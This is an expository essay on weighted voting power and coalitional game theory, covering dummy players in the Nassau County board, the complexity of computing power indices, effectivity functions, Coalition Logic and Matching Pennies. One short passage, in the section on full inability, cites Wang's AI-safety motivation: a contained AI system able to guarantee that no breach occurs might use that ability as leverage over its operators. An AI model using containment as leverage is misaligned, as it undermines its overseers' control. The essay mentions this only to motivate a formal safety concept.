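The Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, had six members, two from the town of Hempstead and one from each of four other municipalities. John Banzhaf applied his index to the board in his 1965 article "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work". Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*, a list that accompanies a mathematics textbook, notes that he used the index to show that the voting system was unfair. The county changed the weights and the quota several times. Macmillan's *Chapter 11 Exercises* gives the figures, and those in the 1964 row were in force when Banzhaf wrote.

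| Year | Quota | Hempstead | North Hempstead | Oyster Bay | Glen Cove | Long Beach | Dummies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 16 | 9 and 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Oyster Bay, Glen Cove, Long Beach |
| 1964 | 58 | 31 and 31 | 21 | 28 | 2 | 2 | North Hempstead, Glen Cove, Long Beach |
| 1970 | 63 | 31 and 31 | 21 | 28 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 1976 | 71 | 35 and 35 | 23 | 32 | 2 | 3 | none |
| 1982 | 65 | 30 and 28 | 15 | 22 | 6 | 7 | none |

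In 1964 North Hempstead had 21 of the 115 votes, about 18%, and no influence. Any two of the three heaviest supervisors had at least 59 votes, enough to win. If only one of the three was in favour, that supervisor's 31 votes at most and the other three members' 25 came to 56, two short of the 58 needed. A dummy can therefore have substantial weight, unlike Luxembourg, if its votes never bring a losing coalition up to the required total.

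The last column assumes that the two Hempstead supervisors vote independently. Together they had 18 votes against a quota of 16 in 1958, and 62 against 58 in 1964, so if they always voted together, Hempstead was a dictator and the other four supervisors were dummies. Raising the quota to 63 in 1970 left Hempstead one vote short. It then needed any one of the other supervisors, so Glen Cove's 2 votes helped it as much as Oyster Bay's 28. In 1982 Hempstead had 58 votes and needed 7 more. Glen Cove had 6, so it was a dummy again if the Hempstead supervisors always voted together.

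In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), New York's highest court cited Banzhaf's article when it set out how to measure a legislator's voting power. It warned that small towns with weighted votes might influence legislation less than if several of them shared a representative in a district of normal size. Under the court's standard, each member's chance of casting the decisive vote should match the share of the population the member represents.

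This standard is hard to meet when one town has most of the people. In *Franklin v. Krause* (1972), a New York trial court objected that a later Nassau plan kept the Hempstead supervisors from carrying a vote by themselves, although Hempstead had 56.27% of the county's population. But if they could carry a vote by themselves and always voted together, every other supervisor would be a dummy. No choice of weights and quota avoids both problems as long as Hempstead votes as a bloc. A federal court declared the county's weighted voting unconstitutional in 1993.

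Weighted voting can also fail to give larger members more power even when no member is a dummy. In 1989 the US Supreme Court struck down the voting system of New York City's Board of Estimate, which gave the five borough presidents equal votes despite their boroughs' unequal populations. Macmillan analyses a proposed replacement with weights based on population. The borough presidents would have had 36 votes in total, three citywide officials would have had 35 each, and the quota would have been 71. To pass a measure, two officials would have needed the support of any one borough president, and one official would have needed all five, so every borough president would again have had the same power, whatever the borough's size.

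### How often dummies arise

One way to test whether Luxembourg and Nassau County are isolated cases is to treat all admissible weighted voting games with a given number of players as equally likely and calculate the share that contain a dummy. Barthélémy, Lepelley and Martin (2013), in *On the likelihood of dummy players in weighted majority games*, found that the probability of a dummy is surprisingly high when there are few players. Barthélémy and Martin (2020), in *Dummy players and the quota in weighted voting games*, extended earlier results for three, four and five players to as many as 15. They found that the probability depends heavily on the quota and identified the quotas that minimize it.

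A small count shows how the quota matters. Suppose three people share 9 votes and each has at least one. There are seven ways to divide the votes, ignoring who gets which share: 7-1-1, 6-2-1, 5-3-1, 5-2-2, 4-4-1, 4-3-2 and 3-3-3. This count leaves out divisions in which one person can win alone, because that person is a dictator and the other two are dummies.

| Quota | Divisions without a dictator | Of these, with a dummy |
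|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 (4-4-1) |
| 7 | 6 | 3 (5-3-1, 4-4-1, 4-3-2) |
| 8 | 7 | 3 (6-2-1, 5-3-1, 4-4-1) |
| 9 | 7 | 0 |

At a quota of 5, a bare majority, any two people can win together because nobody has more than 4 votes, which leaves the other two with at least 5. At a quota of 9, everyone has a veto. At quotas in between, there is a dummy when only one pair can reach the quota. At a quota of 7, half the divisions of the votes have a dummy.

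These probabilities assume that all games are equally likely, but real weights come from negotiations, share purchases and population figures, so they are a poor guide to the chance that a particular treaty contains a dummy. The probabilities still give drafters a good reason to check for one, and to check again if they change the quota.

### Whether people notice

Several laboratory experiments bear on whether people can tell voting weight from voting power. In *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining* (Maaser, Paetzel and Traub, 2019), groups of five divided 150 tokens. A randomly chosen member proposed a division, and the group voted on it. If the proposal failed, another random draw selected the next proposer. In one version, each member had one vote and the quota was three. In another, the members had 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 votes and the quota was 18.

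These are the same game. The three lightest members together have the 18 votes needed to win, and the two heaviest have 17, so any three members win and no two do. In theory, a self-interested proposer keeps 90 tokens and offers 30 to each of two others, which is just enough because a member who votes the proposal down can expect 30 from starting over.

*Power illusion in coalitional bargaining* reports that inexperienced proposers with more votes claimed more for themselves, and that members with more votes received larger offers. These effects shrank or disappeared with experience. Participants learned more slowly in more complex settings and faster if they had a break. None of them was a dummy, so the experiment shows only that people can fail to notice when members with different numbers of votes have equal power. Recognising that a vote has no power at all may be easier or harder.

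In *Meaningful Learning in Weighted Voting Games*, Guerci, Hanaki and Watanabe (2015) gave people a simpler task. Participants repeatedly chose which of two four-member committees to join. The other three members were fictitious, and a theory of voting power determined the payoffs. Participants learned to choose the committee with the higher expected payoff even when the experimenters did not tell them what they had earned. They presumably inferred something from the weights and quotas.

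In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024), three players had five minutes to agree on how to divide money by unrestricted online chat. In one treatment, one of the three was a true dummy, who added nothing to any coalition and so would get nothing under the Shapley value. Dummies still received, on average, a fifth of what the grand coalition was worth, compared with a third under an equal split. This corresponds to a weight of α = 0.6 on equal division in the family of rules that mix equal division with the Shapley value.

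The other players may have paid the dummy out of fairness, whether or not they had noticed that the dummy was useless to them. Equal splits were common throughout the experiment, and players often appealed to fairness in the chat. Lu and Stancsics compare their results with a 1977 experiment by Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth, in which one indispensable player bargained with two interchangeable ones and earned less when the players could communicate more. People who talk to each other may be reluctant to leave someone with nothing.

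### Finding dummies by counting

Aziz shows in a 2009 doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic and complexity aspects of simple coalitional games*, that how hard it is to find dummies depends on how one describes the game. Given a list of the minimal winning coalitions, a single pass finds the dummies, who are the players who appear in none of the coalitions.

Usually one has only the weights and the quota, but some questions are easy to answer from these alone. A player has a veto if everyone else's votes together fall short of the quota, which can be checked with one sum. Testing whether a player is a dummy, however, can mean going through every coalition of the other players. With six players, the other five can form 32 coalitions, which is manageable by hand, but with 50 players, the other 49 can form more than 500 trillion.

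If the lightest player is not a dummy, nobody is, so testing that player first can save work. This holds because if a lighter player is pivotal for some coalition, any heavier player is pivotal for one too. Suppose a losing coalition S wins when the lighter player joins. If the heavier player is not in S, S would also win if that player joined instead. If the heavier player is in S, replacing them with the lighter player gives a coalition that weighs no more than S and so still loses. When the heavier player rejoins, the coalition consists of S plus the lighter player, which wins.

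*Dynamic programming*, which builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones, is also much faster than listing coalitions. A player of weight w is pivotal exactly when the other members of a coalition have between q − w and q − 1 votes, so only their total matters. The method adds the other players one at a time and counts how many coalitions have each total.

*Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games* (Kaczmarek and Rothe, 2025) uses the game [8; 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3] as an example. A player with 2 votes is pivotal when the others in the coalition have a total of 6 or 7 votes. The other five players have weights 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Each row of the table below includes one more of these five, and the columns show how many coalitions have each total.

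| Players taken in so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Every entry is the sum of two entries from the row above. For example, the last row's entry for 6 votes is 2 + 3 = 5, because 2 coalitions have 6 votes without the new player and 3 coalitions with 3 votes reach 6 by adding the new player's 3. Adding the last row's entries for 6 and 7 gives 5 + 3 = 8 coalitions out of 32, so the player's Penrose-Banzhaf index is 1/4.

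For Luxembourg, the same method would start from the other members' weights of 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2. Because these are all even, every odd-numbered column would contain only zeros, including the column for 11, the only total at which Luxembourg could be pivotal.

Filling the table takes roughly as many additions as the number of players times the quota. For a company with 1,000 shareholders and a quota of 500,001 votes, an ordinary computer can do the roughly 500 million additions in seconds. The method becomes impractical when the weights are very large, because the table has a column for every total below the quota. With 30-digit weights, there could be more columns than any computer could store. UPC's *Cooperative Game Theory* (2025), a set of lecture slides, notes that weights can grow exponentially with the number of players and still take up little space when written down. A game with a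 short description may therefore be far too large for this method.

### Why the general problem is hard

No known method finds dummies quickly in every weighted voting game, because the task is connected to the *partition problem*, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

In one example, four players have 3, 5, 6 and 8 votes, which add up to 22, and a fifth player has 1 vote. The quota is 12, one more than half of 22, so the fifth player is pivotal only when it joins a coalition with exactly 11 votes. The players with 3 and 8 votes form such a coalition, leaving out those with 5 and 6, who also have 11 votes together. If the four players have 3, 5, 5 and 9 votes instead, the total is still 22, but no coalition of them has exactly 11, and the fifth player is a dummy. The fifth player is therefore a dummy exactly when the other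 four cannot be split into two groups with equal votes.

The partition problem is *NP-complete*, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check and that a fast general method for finding answers would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Aziz credits Tomomi Matsui and Yasuko Matsui with proving that identifying dummies from the weights and the quota is at least as hard as the partition problem.

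It is easier to prove that a player is not a dummy than to prove that it is one. One example is enough to show that North Hempstead had influence in 1970: the two Hempstead supervisors had 62 votes and needed 63. Proving that a player is a dummy requires ruling out every coalition, and there may be no short argument that does so. There happens to be a short argument for Luxembourg because all the other weights were even.

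Computing a power index is harder still, because it requires counting all the coalitions for which a player is pivotal, whereas one such coalition is enough to show that the player is not a dummy. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2024) recount in *Control by Adding Players* that earlier work proved that computing either the Penrose-Banzhaf or the Shapley-Shubik index is complete for #P, a class of problems that involve counting solutions.

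In a 2024 paper, Kaczmarek and Rothe studied whether someone can change a given player's power in a weighted voting game, or prevent it from changing, by adding up to k new members from a list while the quota stays the same. The goal may be to raise the player's power, lower it, keep it the same, keep it from falling, or keep it from rising. They illustrate the last goal with Poland, which might insist that Germany's power must not increase if Ukraine joins the European Union.

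They proved that all five versions are complete for the class NP^PP, for both indices. Roughly, one has to find the right set of members to add, and even checking a proposed set requires comparing the number of coalitions for which the player is pivotal before and after adding them. The 2025 paper proves the same for removing members, on the Penrose-Banzhaf index, when the goal is to lower a player's power, keep it from rising or keep it unchanged.

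Their small example shows that the effect of removing a player is hard to judge by eye. In [8; 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3], a player with 2 votes has an index of 1/4. If a player with 3 votes leaves, that index falls to (2 + 1)/16 = 3/16 (second-to-last row of the table). If another player with 2 votes leaves instead, it stays at 1/4. Only the departure of a dummy is sure to leave everyone else's power unchanged. In one of Macmillan's exercises, a committee member resigns after discovering that he is a dummy, and the other members' Shapley-Shubik indices do not change.

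Kaczmarek and Rothe regard the hardness of these problems as protection against tampering, since software that solves many NP-complete problems well is unlikely to work on this class. But a hardness proof concerns the worst cases, and the cases in their proofs use weights with enormous numbers of digits. In a union of 27 countries with moderate weights, anyone who wants to know which single departure would weaken a rival can try removing each of the other 26 and build a table for each case.

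## What a coalition can force, whatever the others do

A motion either passes or fails, so a list of the winning coalitions shows who can pass it and who can stop it. When a situation has more than two possible outcomes, a coalition may be able to rule out some of them without being able to choose among the rest. Game theorists describe this kind of power with an *effectivity function*.

Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, use the example of two people who each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Suppose there are three outcomes: they meet at Bach, they meet at Stravinsky, or they miss each other. Either person can rule out a meeting at Stravinsky by going to Bach, but cannot guarantee that the other will be there.

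The effectivity function E assigns to each coalition C a collection of sets of outcomes, E(C). A set X belongs to E(C) when

there is a joint action of C such that, for every joint action of the players outside C, the outcome lies in X.

The coalition can then *force* X. A set of outcomes is an *event*. For example, the event that the two people meet contains two of the three outcomes. The table lists only the smallest events that each coalition can force, because a coalition that can force an event can also force any event that contains it.

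| Coalition | Smallest events it can force |
|---|---|
| Neither person (the empty coalition) | {Bach, Stravinsky, miss} |
| Either person alone | {Bach, miss} and {Stravinsky, miss} |
| Both together | {Bach}, {Stravinsky} and {miss} |

The empty coalition does nothing, so it can force only what happens in any case.

Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced effectivity functions in 1982, in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, to describe the blocking power of coalitions in a voting committee. A coalition that can force an event can block every outcome outside it. Keiding and Peleg (2002), in *Representation of effectivity functions in coalition proof Nash equilibrium*, suggest also reading the function as a constitution that gives each coalition the right to demand that society's choice fall within certain sets.

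### Coalition Logic

Pauly based *Coalition Logic* on this kind of guarantee. Its characteristic formula, [C]φ, means that coalition C can force φ to be true, where φ is a statement such as "the motion passes". In *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, Pauly (2002) explains that simpler logics of action were not enough because they gave each agent a separate list of the states it could bring about. This leaves open what happens when one agent pushes a door and another holds it shut. In Coalition Logic, the actions of all the players together determine the next state.

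Pauly gave a complete set of axioms for the logic and proved that deciding whether a formula is true in some game is PSPACE-complete. The problem is therefore among the hardest a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It is this hard because players can combine their strategies. If they couldn't, it would be NP-complete, like the partition problem.

The same approach covers procedures with several rounds, since each outcome is a state in which the players may face another game. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, considers a body of six members that may adopt one of two versions of a law. A subcommittee of members 2, 3 and 4 chooses a version by majority, and the full body then votes on it, with member 1, the chair, breaking ties. If the body rejects the proposal, the subcommittee makes another, and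 this can go on indefinitely.

Coalitions of the same size differ greatly in what they can force. Members 1, 2 and 3 can pass either version, because they have a majority on the subcommittee and half the votes in the full body, including the chair's. Members 1, 4 and 5 can ensure that some version passes but cannot choose which one, and they can also reject every proposal indefinitely. Members 2, 3 and 4 control what the body votes on but cannot get it adopted without the chair, so they can only guarantee that any law that passes is the version they want. Members 4, 5 and 6 have virtually no power, because the other three can force any outcome on their own.

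### Acting first and answering

To force an outcome, a coalition must have a single joint action that produces it whatever the others do. A coalition that knows what the others are doing can often secure the outcome without such an action, because it can match its action to theirs. Game theorists distinguish these two powers.

- C is *alpha-effective* for X if there is a joint action of C such that, for every joint action of the others, the outcome lies in X.
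- C is *beta-effective* for X if, for every joint action of the others, there is a joint action of C such that the outcome lies in X.

The definitions of alpha- and beta-effectiveness differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every". Each concertgoer is beta-effective for a meeting, because they can go to the same concert as the other person if they know which one that is. They are not alpha-effective for it, because whichever concert they choose, the other person might be at a different one.

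A coalition that is alpha-effective for an event is also beta-effective for it, because it can answer whatever the others do with the action that guarantees the event. For the grand coalition the two powers are the same, because there are no other players to answer. Keiding and Peleg also note that a coalition C is beta-effective for an event X exactly when the remaining players are not alpha-effective for the opposite of X. If the others had an action that guaranteed the opposite, C would have no answer to it. If they have no such action, C has an answer to each of their actions. So beta-effectivity can be worked out from the effectivity function.

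In a vote with a fixed quota, a coalition that cannot pass a motion by itself also cannot pass it in response to everyone else voting no, so the two powers coincide. *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (2017) calls a game form *tight* if they coincide for every coalition and every event. Keiding and Peleg found that the powers also coincide in another large class of cases, where the game has a *coalition-proof Nash equilibrium* whatever the players' preferences. This is a choice of strategies from which no group can profitably deviate in a way that all its members and subgroups would stick to.

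From here on, "force" means alpha-effectivity. A coalition with only beta-effectivity needs to learn what the others are choosing or move after them, and it can do neither when everyone chooses simultaneously.

### What makes a list of powers consistent

Not every assignment of events to coalitions describes powers that players could actually have. If some players could force a motion through and the remaining players could force it to fail, the two groups could use their powers at the same time and no outcome would be possible. Pauly called an effectivity function *playable* if it meets these conditions:

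- *Liveness*: no coalition can force the empty event, which contains no outcomes.
- *Safety*: every coalition can force the event that contains all outcomes.
- *Outcome monotonicity*: a coalition that can force an event can force every larger event that contains it.
- *Superadditivity*: if C can force X, D can force Y, and the two coalitions have no members in common, then together they can force X and Y at once.
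- *N-maximality*: the grand coalition, N, can force every event whose opposite is not certain to happen.

Liveness, safety and outcome monotonicity are largely routine conditions, while superadditivity explains why coalitions are worth forming. C and D can together guarantee both of their results if each carries out the joint action it would have used separately, because C's guarantee holds whatever D does and D's holds whatever C does. The coalitions must not overlap, because a shared member might have to do two different things at once.

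Two further laws follow from superadditivity. First, a coalition never loses power by admitting new members. By safety, the newcomers can force the event that contains all outcomes, so the enlarged coalition can force whatever the old one could. The second law is *regularity*: if C can force X, the players outside C cannot force the opposite of X. Otherwise all the players together could force both X and its opposite, which is the empty event, and liveness rules that out.

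Superadditivity sets only a minimum on a coalition's power, which can exceed the sum of its members' separate powers. If both concertgoers choose Bach, each forces the event {Bach, miss}. Combining these two guarantees still yields only {Bach, miss}, even though the two people are certain to meet there.

The discrepancy arises because "miss" covers two situations, which differ in who went where. If the model treats these as separate outcomes, each person can guarantee being at Bach by choosing it, and the two guarantees together ensure that they meet. Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and Lang (2012), in *Effectivity functions and efficient coalitions in Boolean games*, prove a general result of this kind for *Boolean games*, in which each player sets certain variables to true or false and the outcome is the complete list of settings. A coalition in such a game can force exactly what its members'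 separate powers together guarantee. How much a coalition adds to its members' separate powers therefore depends partly on how finely the model distinguishes outcomes.

N-maximality means that the grand coalition can bring about anything that is possible. The empty coalition can force an event only if every combination of actions leads to it. So if the empty coalition cannot force the opposite of X, some combination of actions leads to X, and all the players together can choose that combination. This assumes that the players' actions fully determine the outcome. To model a procedure with a lottery, one usually adds chance as another player.

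Pauly used these conditions to prove that, unless one player is a dictator, the players together can force something that no individual can. The argument is short when there are finitely many outcomes. Suppose each outcome can be forced by some individual, not necessarily the same one. If Ann could force one outcome and Bob a different one, superadditivity would let them force both at once, which is impossible. The same person must therefore be able to force every outcome, and that person is a dictator.

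### The correction for infinitely many outcomes

Every game form produces a playable effectivity function. Goranko and colleagues showed that the converse can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes, so in that case the playability conditions are not a complete account of how powers can be distributed in a game. Pauly (2001), in the doctoral thesis *Logic for Social Software*, had stated that every playable effectivity function comes from some game form.

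Their counterexample has a single player, and the outcomes are the natural numbers. The player can force any infinite set of numbers, such as the even numbers, but no finite set. The empty coalition can force any set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. These powers satisfy every condition on the list, but no game form produces them, because in a game form with one player, each action leads to one particular number. If some action led to 7, the player could force {7}, which is finite.

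In the example, each number is certain not to come up, yet some number must. This cannot happen with finitely many outcomes. Suppose the grand coalition could force a finite event X but no single outcome in X. By N-maximality, each outcome in X would be certain not to happen. Applying superadditivity once for each outcome would then show that X as a whole was certain not to happen, so the grand coalition could not force it. This argument doesn't work if X is infinite, because it would require infinitely many applications of superadditivity.

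Goranko and colleagues therefore added a condition: whenever the grand coalition can force an event, it can force some single outcome in that event. They called effectivity functions that also meet this condition *truly playable* and proved that these are exactly the ones that come from game forms. They traced the error in Pauly's proof to the empty coalition. The proof guarantees an event by fixing the strategies of a coalition's members, but the empty coalition has no members.

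The correction does not affect committees, elections or any other procedure with finitely many outcomes. It also leaves the axioms of Coalition Logic unchanged, because no formula of the logic can distinguish playable effectivity functions from truly playable ones. Adding one player who picks a single outcome from those the others leave open repairs the infinite cases, without changing the powers of any non-empty coalition of the original players.

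Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that three assumptions behind the conditions are too strong: that every coalition always has a joint action available, that separate coalitions can always combine their available actions, and that the actions of all the players together lead to a unique outcome. The second assumption fails if two drivers can each take the last parking space, since they cannot both take it. One could treat their actions as attempts and add a rule for what happens when both try, but then at least one driver can no longer be sure of getting the space.

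An effectivity function also omits some facts about who decides what. In an example from *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026), two robots, a and b, control a warehouse gate. Robot a can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision to b. In one version, b's command decides the outcome when a delegates, while in the other, the gate closes whenever a delegates. The two versions have identical effectivity functions, because in both a can force the gate open or shut and b alone can force neither.

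Chen and colleagues distinguish the versions by listing a coalition's *actual powers*, the exact sets of outcomes that its actions leave open. Delegating leaves both outcomes open in the first version and only one in the second. This difference does not affect what anyone can guarantee, but it could matter to a player who prefers to leave a choice to someone else.

### Control, one-sided power and full inability

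In *Beyond Ability*, Wang divides coalitions into four classes according to whether they can force a given event and whether they can force its opposite.

| Can force the event | Can force the opposite | Case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | full control | a dictator deciding whether a motion passes |
| yes | no | power to force the event only | one of several monitors who can each trigger a shutdown |
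| no | yes | power to force the opposite only | a veto holder, when the event is that a motion passes |
| no | no | full inability | one voter in a three-person majority vote |

The monitor can force a shutdown but cannot prevent one, because another monitor may trigger it. Likewise, each player in the voting game [1; 1, 1] can pass a motion but cannot stop the other from passing one. In the three-person vote, a single voter can neither pass a motion that the other two oppose nor stop one that they support. Any two voters have full control, because they can pass a motion by both voting yes and defeat it by both voting no.

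The cases also differ in what remains possible after the coalition acts. A coalition with full control has one action that guarantees the event and another that rules it out. The veto holder can settle the matter only by voting no, since voting yes leaves both outcomes possible. If a coalition has full inability, both outcomes remain possible whatever it does.

The wording of an event determines whether a one-sided power is a power to force the event or to force its opposite. If the event is that the motion fails, the veto holder can force it and belongs with the monitor. Replacing an event with its opposite does not change full control or full inability.

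If a coalition C has full control over an event, the remaining players have full inability. By regularity, they cannot force the opposite of anything C can force, and since C can force both the event and its opposite, they can force neither. The converse does not hold in general, as Matching Pennies shows, but it holds when the event is determined, meaning that for every coalition, either it can force the event or the remaining players can force the opposite.

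We can infer less about the other players from one-sided power. If C can force only the event, the others cannot force its opposite, but they may also be able to force the event, as the other monitors can. Similarly, in a company where every motion needs unanimous support, each shareholder can block a motion, and so can all the others.

If a coalition is fully unable to settle an event, so is every smaller coalition within it. Adding members never reduces a coalition's power, so if some members could force the event by themselves, the whole coalition could force it too. The same reasoning applies to the opposite of the event. For example, in a majority vote among nine people with one vote each, if a given group of four can neither pass nor block a motion, there is no need to check the 14 smaller groups that its members could form.

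If a coalition has full control, so does every larger coalition that contains it. A coalition with one-sided power keeps that power as members join, and may acquire full control. In [100; 50, 49, 1], for example, the shareholder with 50 votes can only block a motion. That shareholder and the holder of 49 votes can still only block together, but all three shareholders together can also pass a motion.

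Wang proves a further law about events between two others. Suppose a council is setting a budget, and one member can guarantee neither that the budget will be at least 10 million nor that it will stay below 30 million. Then the member has full inability over whether the budget reaches 20 million, because guaranteeing at least 20 million would also guarantee at least 10, and guaranteeing less than 20 would also guarantee less than 30.

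### What the four cases add to "cannot force"

Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, had earlier studied only a coalition's inability to force a given event. This inability, too, passes down to smaller coalitions. It also passes from easier goals to harder ones. For example, a coalition that cannot guarantee at least 10 million cannot guarantee at least 20 million. But a coalition that can force neither of two events may still be able to ensure that at least one of them happens. Someone who goes to the Bach concert can guarantee neither a meeting there nor a miss, but can guarantee one or the other.

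The plain notion does not distinguish the veto holder from the voter in the three-person majority. Neither can pass a motion alone, but on their own the veto holder can stop every motion and the voter can stop none. If a coalition cannot force an event, its opponents may still be unable to force the opposite, so one has to check their power separately. Wang warns that the opponents may have a counter to each of the coalition's actions but no single action that defeats them all, in which case they may have only beta-effectivity.

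If a player can both force an event and prevent it, the other players can do neither. The power to force the event is not enough to guarantee this. If one monitor can force a shutdown, for example, the others may also be able to force one.

Wang wants the stricter notion partly because of AI safety. A contained system that can guarantee no breach will occur might use this ability as leverage, so Wang suggests that designers may want the system to have full inability over a breach. This safety requirement is incomplete, because the system's full inability does not imply that its operators can prevent a breach.

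Wang acknowledges that full inability adds nothing to what Coalition Logic can express. The term is short for two statements that the logic already contains, that C cannot force φ and that C cannot force the opposite of φ. Replacing the term with these two statements wherever it appears does not change what is provable.

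## Matching Pennies: no control for either player, full control for both

In Matching Pennies, both players have full inability at the same time. The table gives the result for each combination of faces.

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows heads** | match | mismatch |
| **Player 1 shows tails** | mismatch | match |

Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 chooses the column. To force a match, player 1 would need a row with a match in both cells, and to force a mismatch, a row with a mismatch in both. Each row contains one match and one mismatch, so player 1 can force neither. The same is true of each column, so player 2 can force neither. Together, the players choose the cell. They get a match if both show heads and a mismatch if only one does, so the pair has full control.

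All of this concerns only whether the coins match. Each player fully controls which face their own coin shows, but neither face alone determines whether the two match.

Only the two players together can force a match, just as a two-member committee that needs both votes can pass a motion only if both members vote for it. In a vote, a coalition can block whatever the remaining players cannot pass by themselves, so either committee member can stop a motion by voting no. This rule fails in Matching Pennies, because neither player can force a match alone, yet neither can prevent one alone.

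In Matching Pennies, a match is not a determined event. Le Roux, Martin-Dorel and Smaus (2017), in *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle*, apply the idea of determinacy to whole game forms with two players. A game form is determined if, however each outcome is labelled as a win for player 1 or player 2, one of them has a strategy that wins whatever the other does. Equivalently, for every set of outcomes, either player 1 can force an outcome in the set or player 2 can force one outside it. Matching Pennies is not determined, because neither player can guarantee a win when a match counts as a win for one and a mismatch as a win for the other.

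A game form can fail the test even if one player has some power. In an example from Le Roux and colleagues, player 1 chooses between two rows, player 2 chooses among three columns, and the outcomes are X, Y and Z.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | X | Y | Z |
| **Bottom** | Y | Z | X |

Each column leaves out one outcome, so player 2 can rule out any one of the three, while player 1 can rule out none. Suppose player 1 wins if the outcome is X or Y, and player 2 wins if it is Z. Neither has a winning strategy, because both of player 1's rows contain Z and none of player 2's columns contains only Z.

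### Pivotal in every cell

Turning over one coin always changes the result, because matching coins then differ and differing coins then match. Each player is therefore pivotal in all four cells of the coin table, whereas a dummy in a vote is never pivotal.

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) calls the Penrose-Banzhaf index *influence*. It is the share of all vote combinations in which a voter is pivotal. Each player in Matching Pennies has an influence of 1, the highest possible value.

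In a two-way vote, only a dictator has an influence of 1. This is because ordinary voting rules are *monotone*, the term in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024) for rules under which an extra yes never turns a win into a loss. If a voter is pivotal in every combination of votes under such a rule, switching their vote from no to yes always changes the result from no to yes, so the result always matches their vote.

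The coin game is not monotone, because turning a coin from tails to heads creates a match if the other coin shows heads and destroys one if the other shows tails. A player can therefore be certain that turning their coin will change the outcome without knowing whether it will create or destroy a match.

For any event, a player is pivotal in every action profile if and only if the other players, acting together, have full inability.

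If player i is pivotal in every profile, then whatever the others do, i has one action that brings the event about and another that prevents it, so the others can guarantee neither the event nor its opposite. Conversely, if there is a profile in which i is not pivotal, the others can play their parts in it and the result will be the same whatever i does, so they can guarantee one of the two.

With two players, "the remaining players" means the other player. Neither player can control whether the pennies match, because the other can always change the outcome. So being always pivotal limits what everyone else can guarantee, but does not enable a player to guarantee anything. A dictator has both kinds of power, so the two are easy to confuse.

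The same fact explains why the usual version of the game, in which player 1 wants a match and player 2 a mismatch, has no stable pair of choices. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) notes that in each of the four cells, one player would do better by switching. That player is the loser, who is pivotal and so can always win by switching.

Le Roux and colleagues generalize the connection to games that one player wins and the other loses. Such a game has a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, exactly when one of the players has a winning strategy. In an equilibrium, the loser cannot win by switching, so the winner's strategy beats everything the loser could try. Conversely, if one player uses a winning strategy, that player has nothing to gain by switching, and the other loses whatever they do.

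They also prove that any determined two-player game form with finitely many outcomes has an equilibrium as long as the players' preferences contain no cycles. They checked the proof with Coq and Isabelle, two programs that verify every step of a mathematical argument.

### Letting one player see the other's coin

Suppose player 1 puts down a coin first and player 2 looks at it before choosing. A strategy for player 2 is now a plan that assigns a reply to each face. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) treats such procedures in this way. There are two possible replies to each of the two faces, so player 2 has four plans.

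| Player 2's plan | Player 1 shows heads | Player 1 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always show heads | match | mismatch |
| Always show tails | mismatch | match |
| Copy player 1 | match | match |
| Do the opposite of player 1 | mismatch | mismatch |

Player 2 can guarantee a match by copying player 1 or a mismatch by doing the opposite, and so has full control. Player 1 still has full inability, but is no longer pivotal everywhere, because player 1's choice makes no difference if player 2 copies.

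Player 1 has become a dummy with respect to the match. Player 2 can force either result alone, so player 1 adds nothing by joining player 2, and player 1 alone can force neither result. Yet if player 2 decides to show heads whatever player 1 does, the result depends entirely on player 1. In a vote with a fixed quota, a voter who adds nothing to any coalition is never pivotal. Player 1 can be pivotal here because player 2 can decide the result but may choose not to.

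Player 2's control comes from seeing the first coin. If player 1 hides the coin under a cup and player 2 chooses an hour later, the game is the same as when they choose simultaneously. The order of moves matters only if it changes what the later player knows.

Logicians use this distinction in *independence-friendly logic*, in which a sentence describes a game between Eloise, who tries to verify it, and Abelard, who tries to falsify it. The sentence is true if Eloise has a winning strategy and false if Abelard has one. In an example from *"Iff" is not expressible in independence-friendly logic* (2008), Abelard picks an object and Eloise then picks another. When there is more than one object, Eloise can always win if she sees Abelard's choice, but neither player has a winning strategy if she must choose without seeing it.

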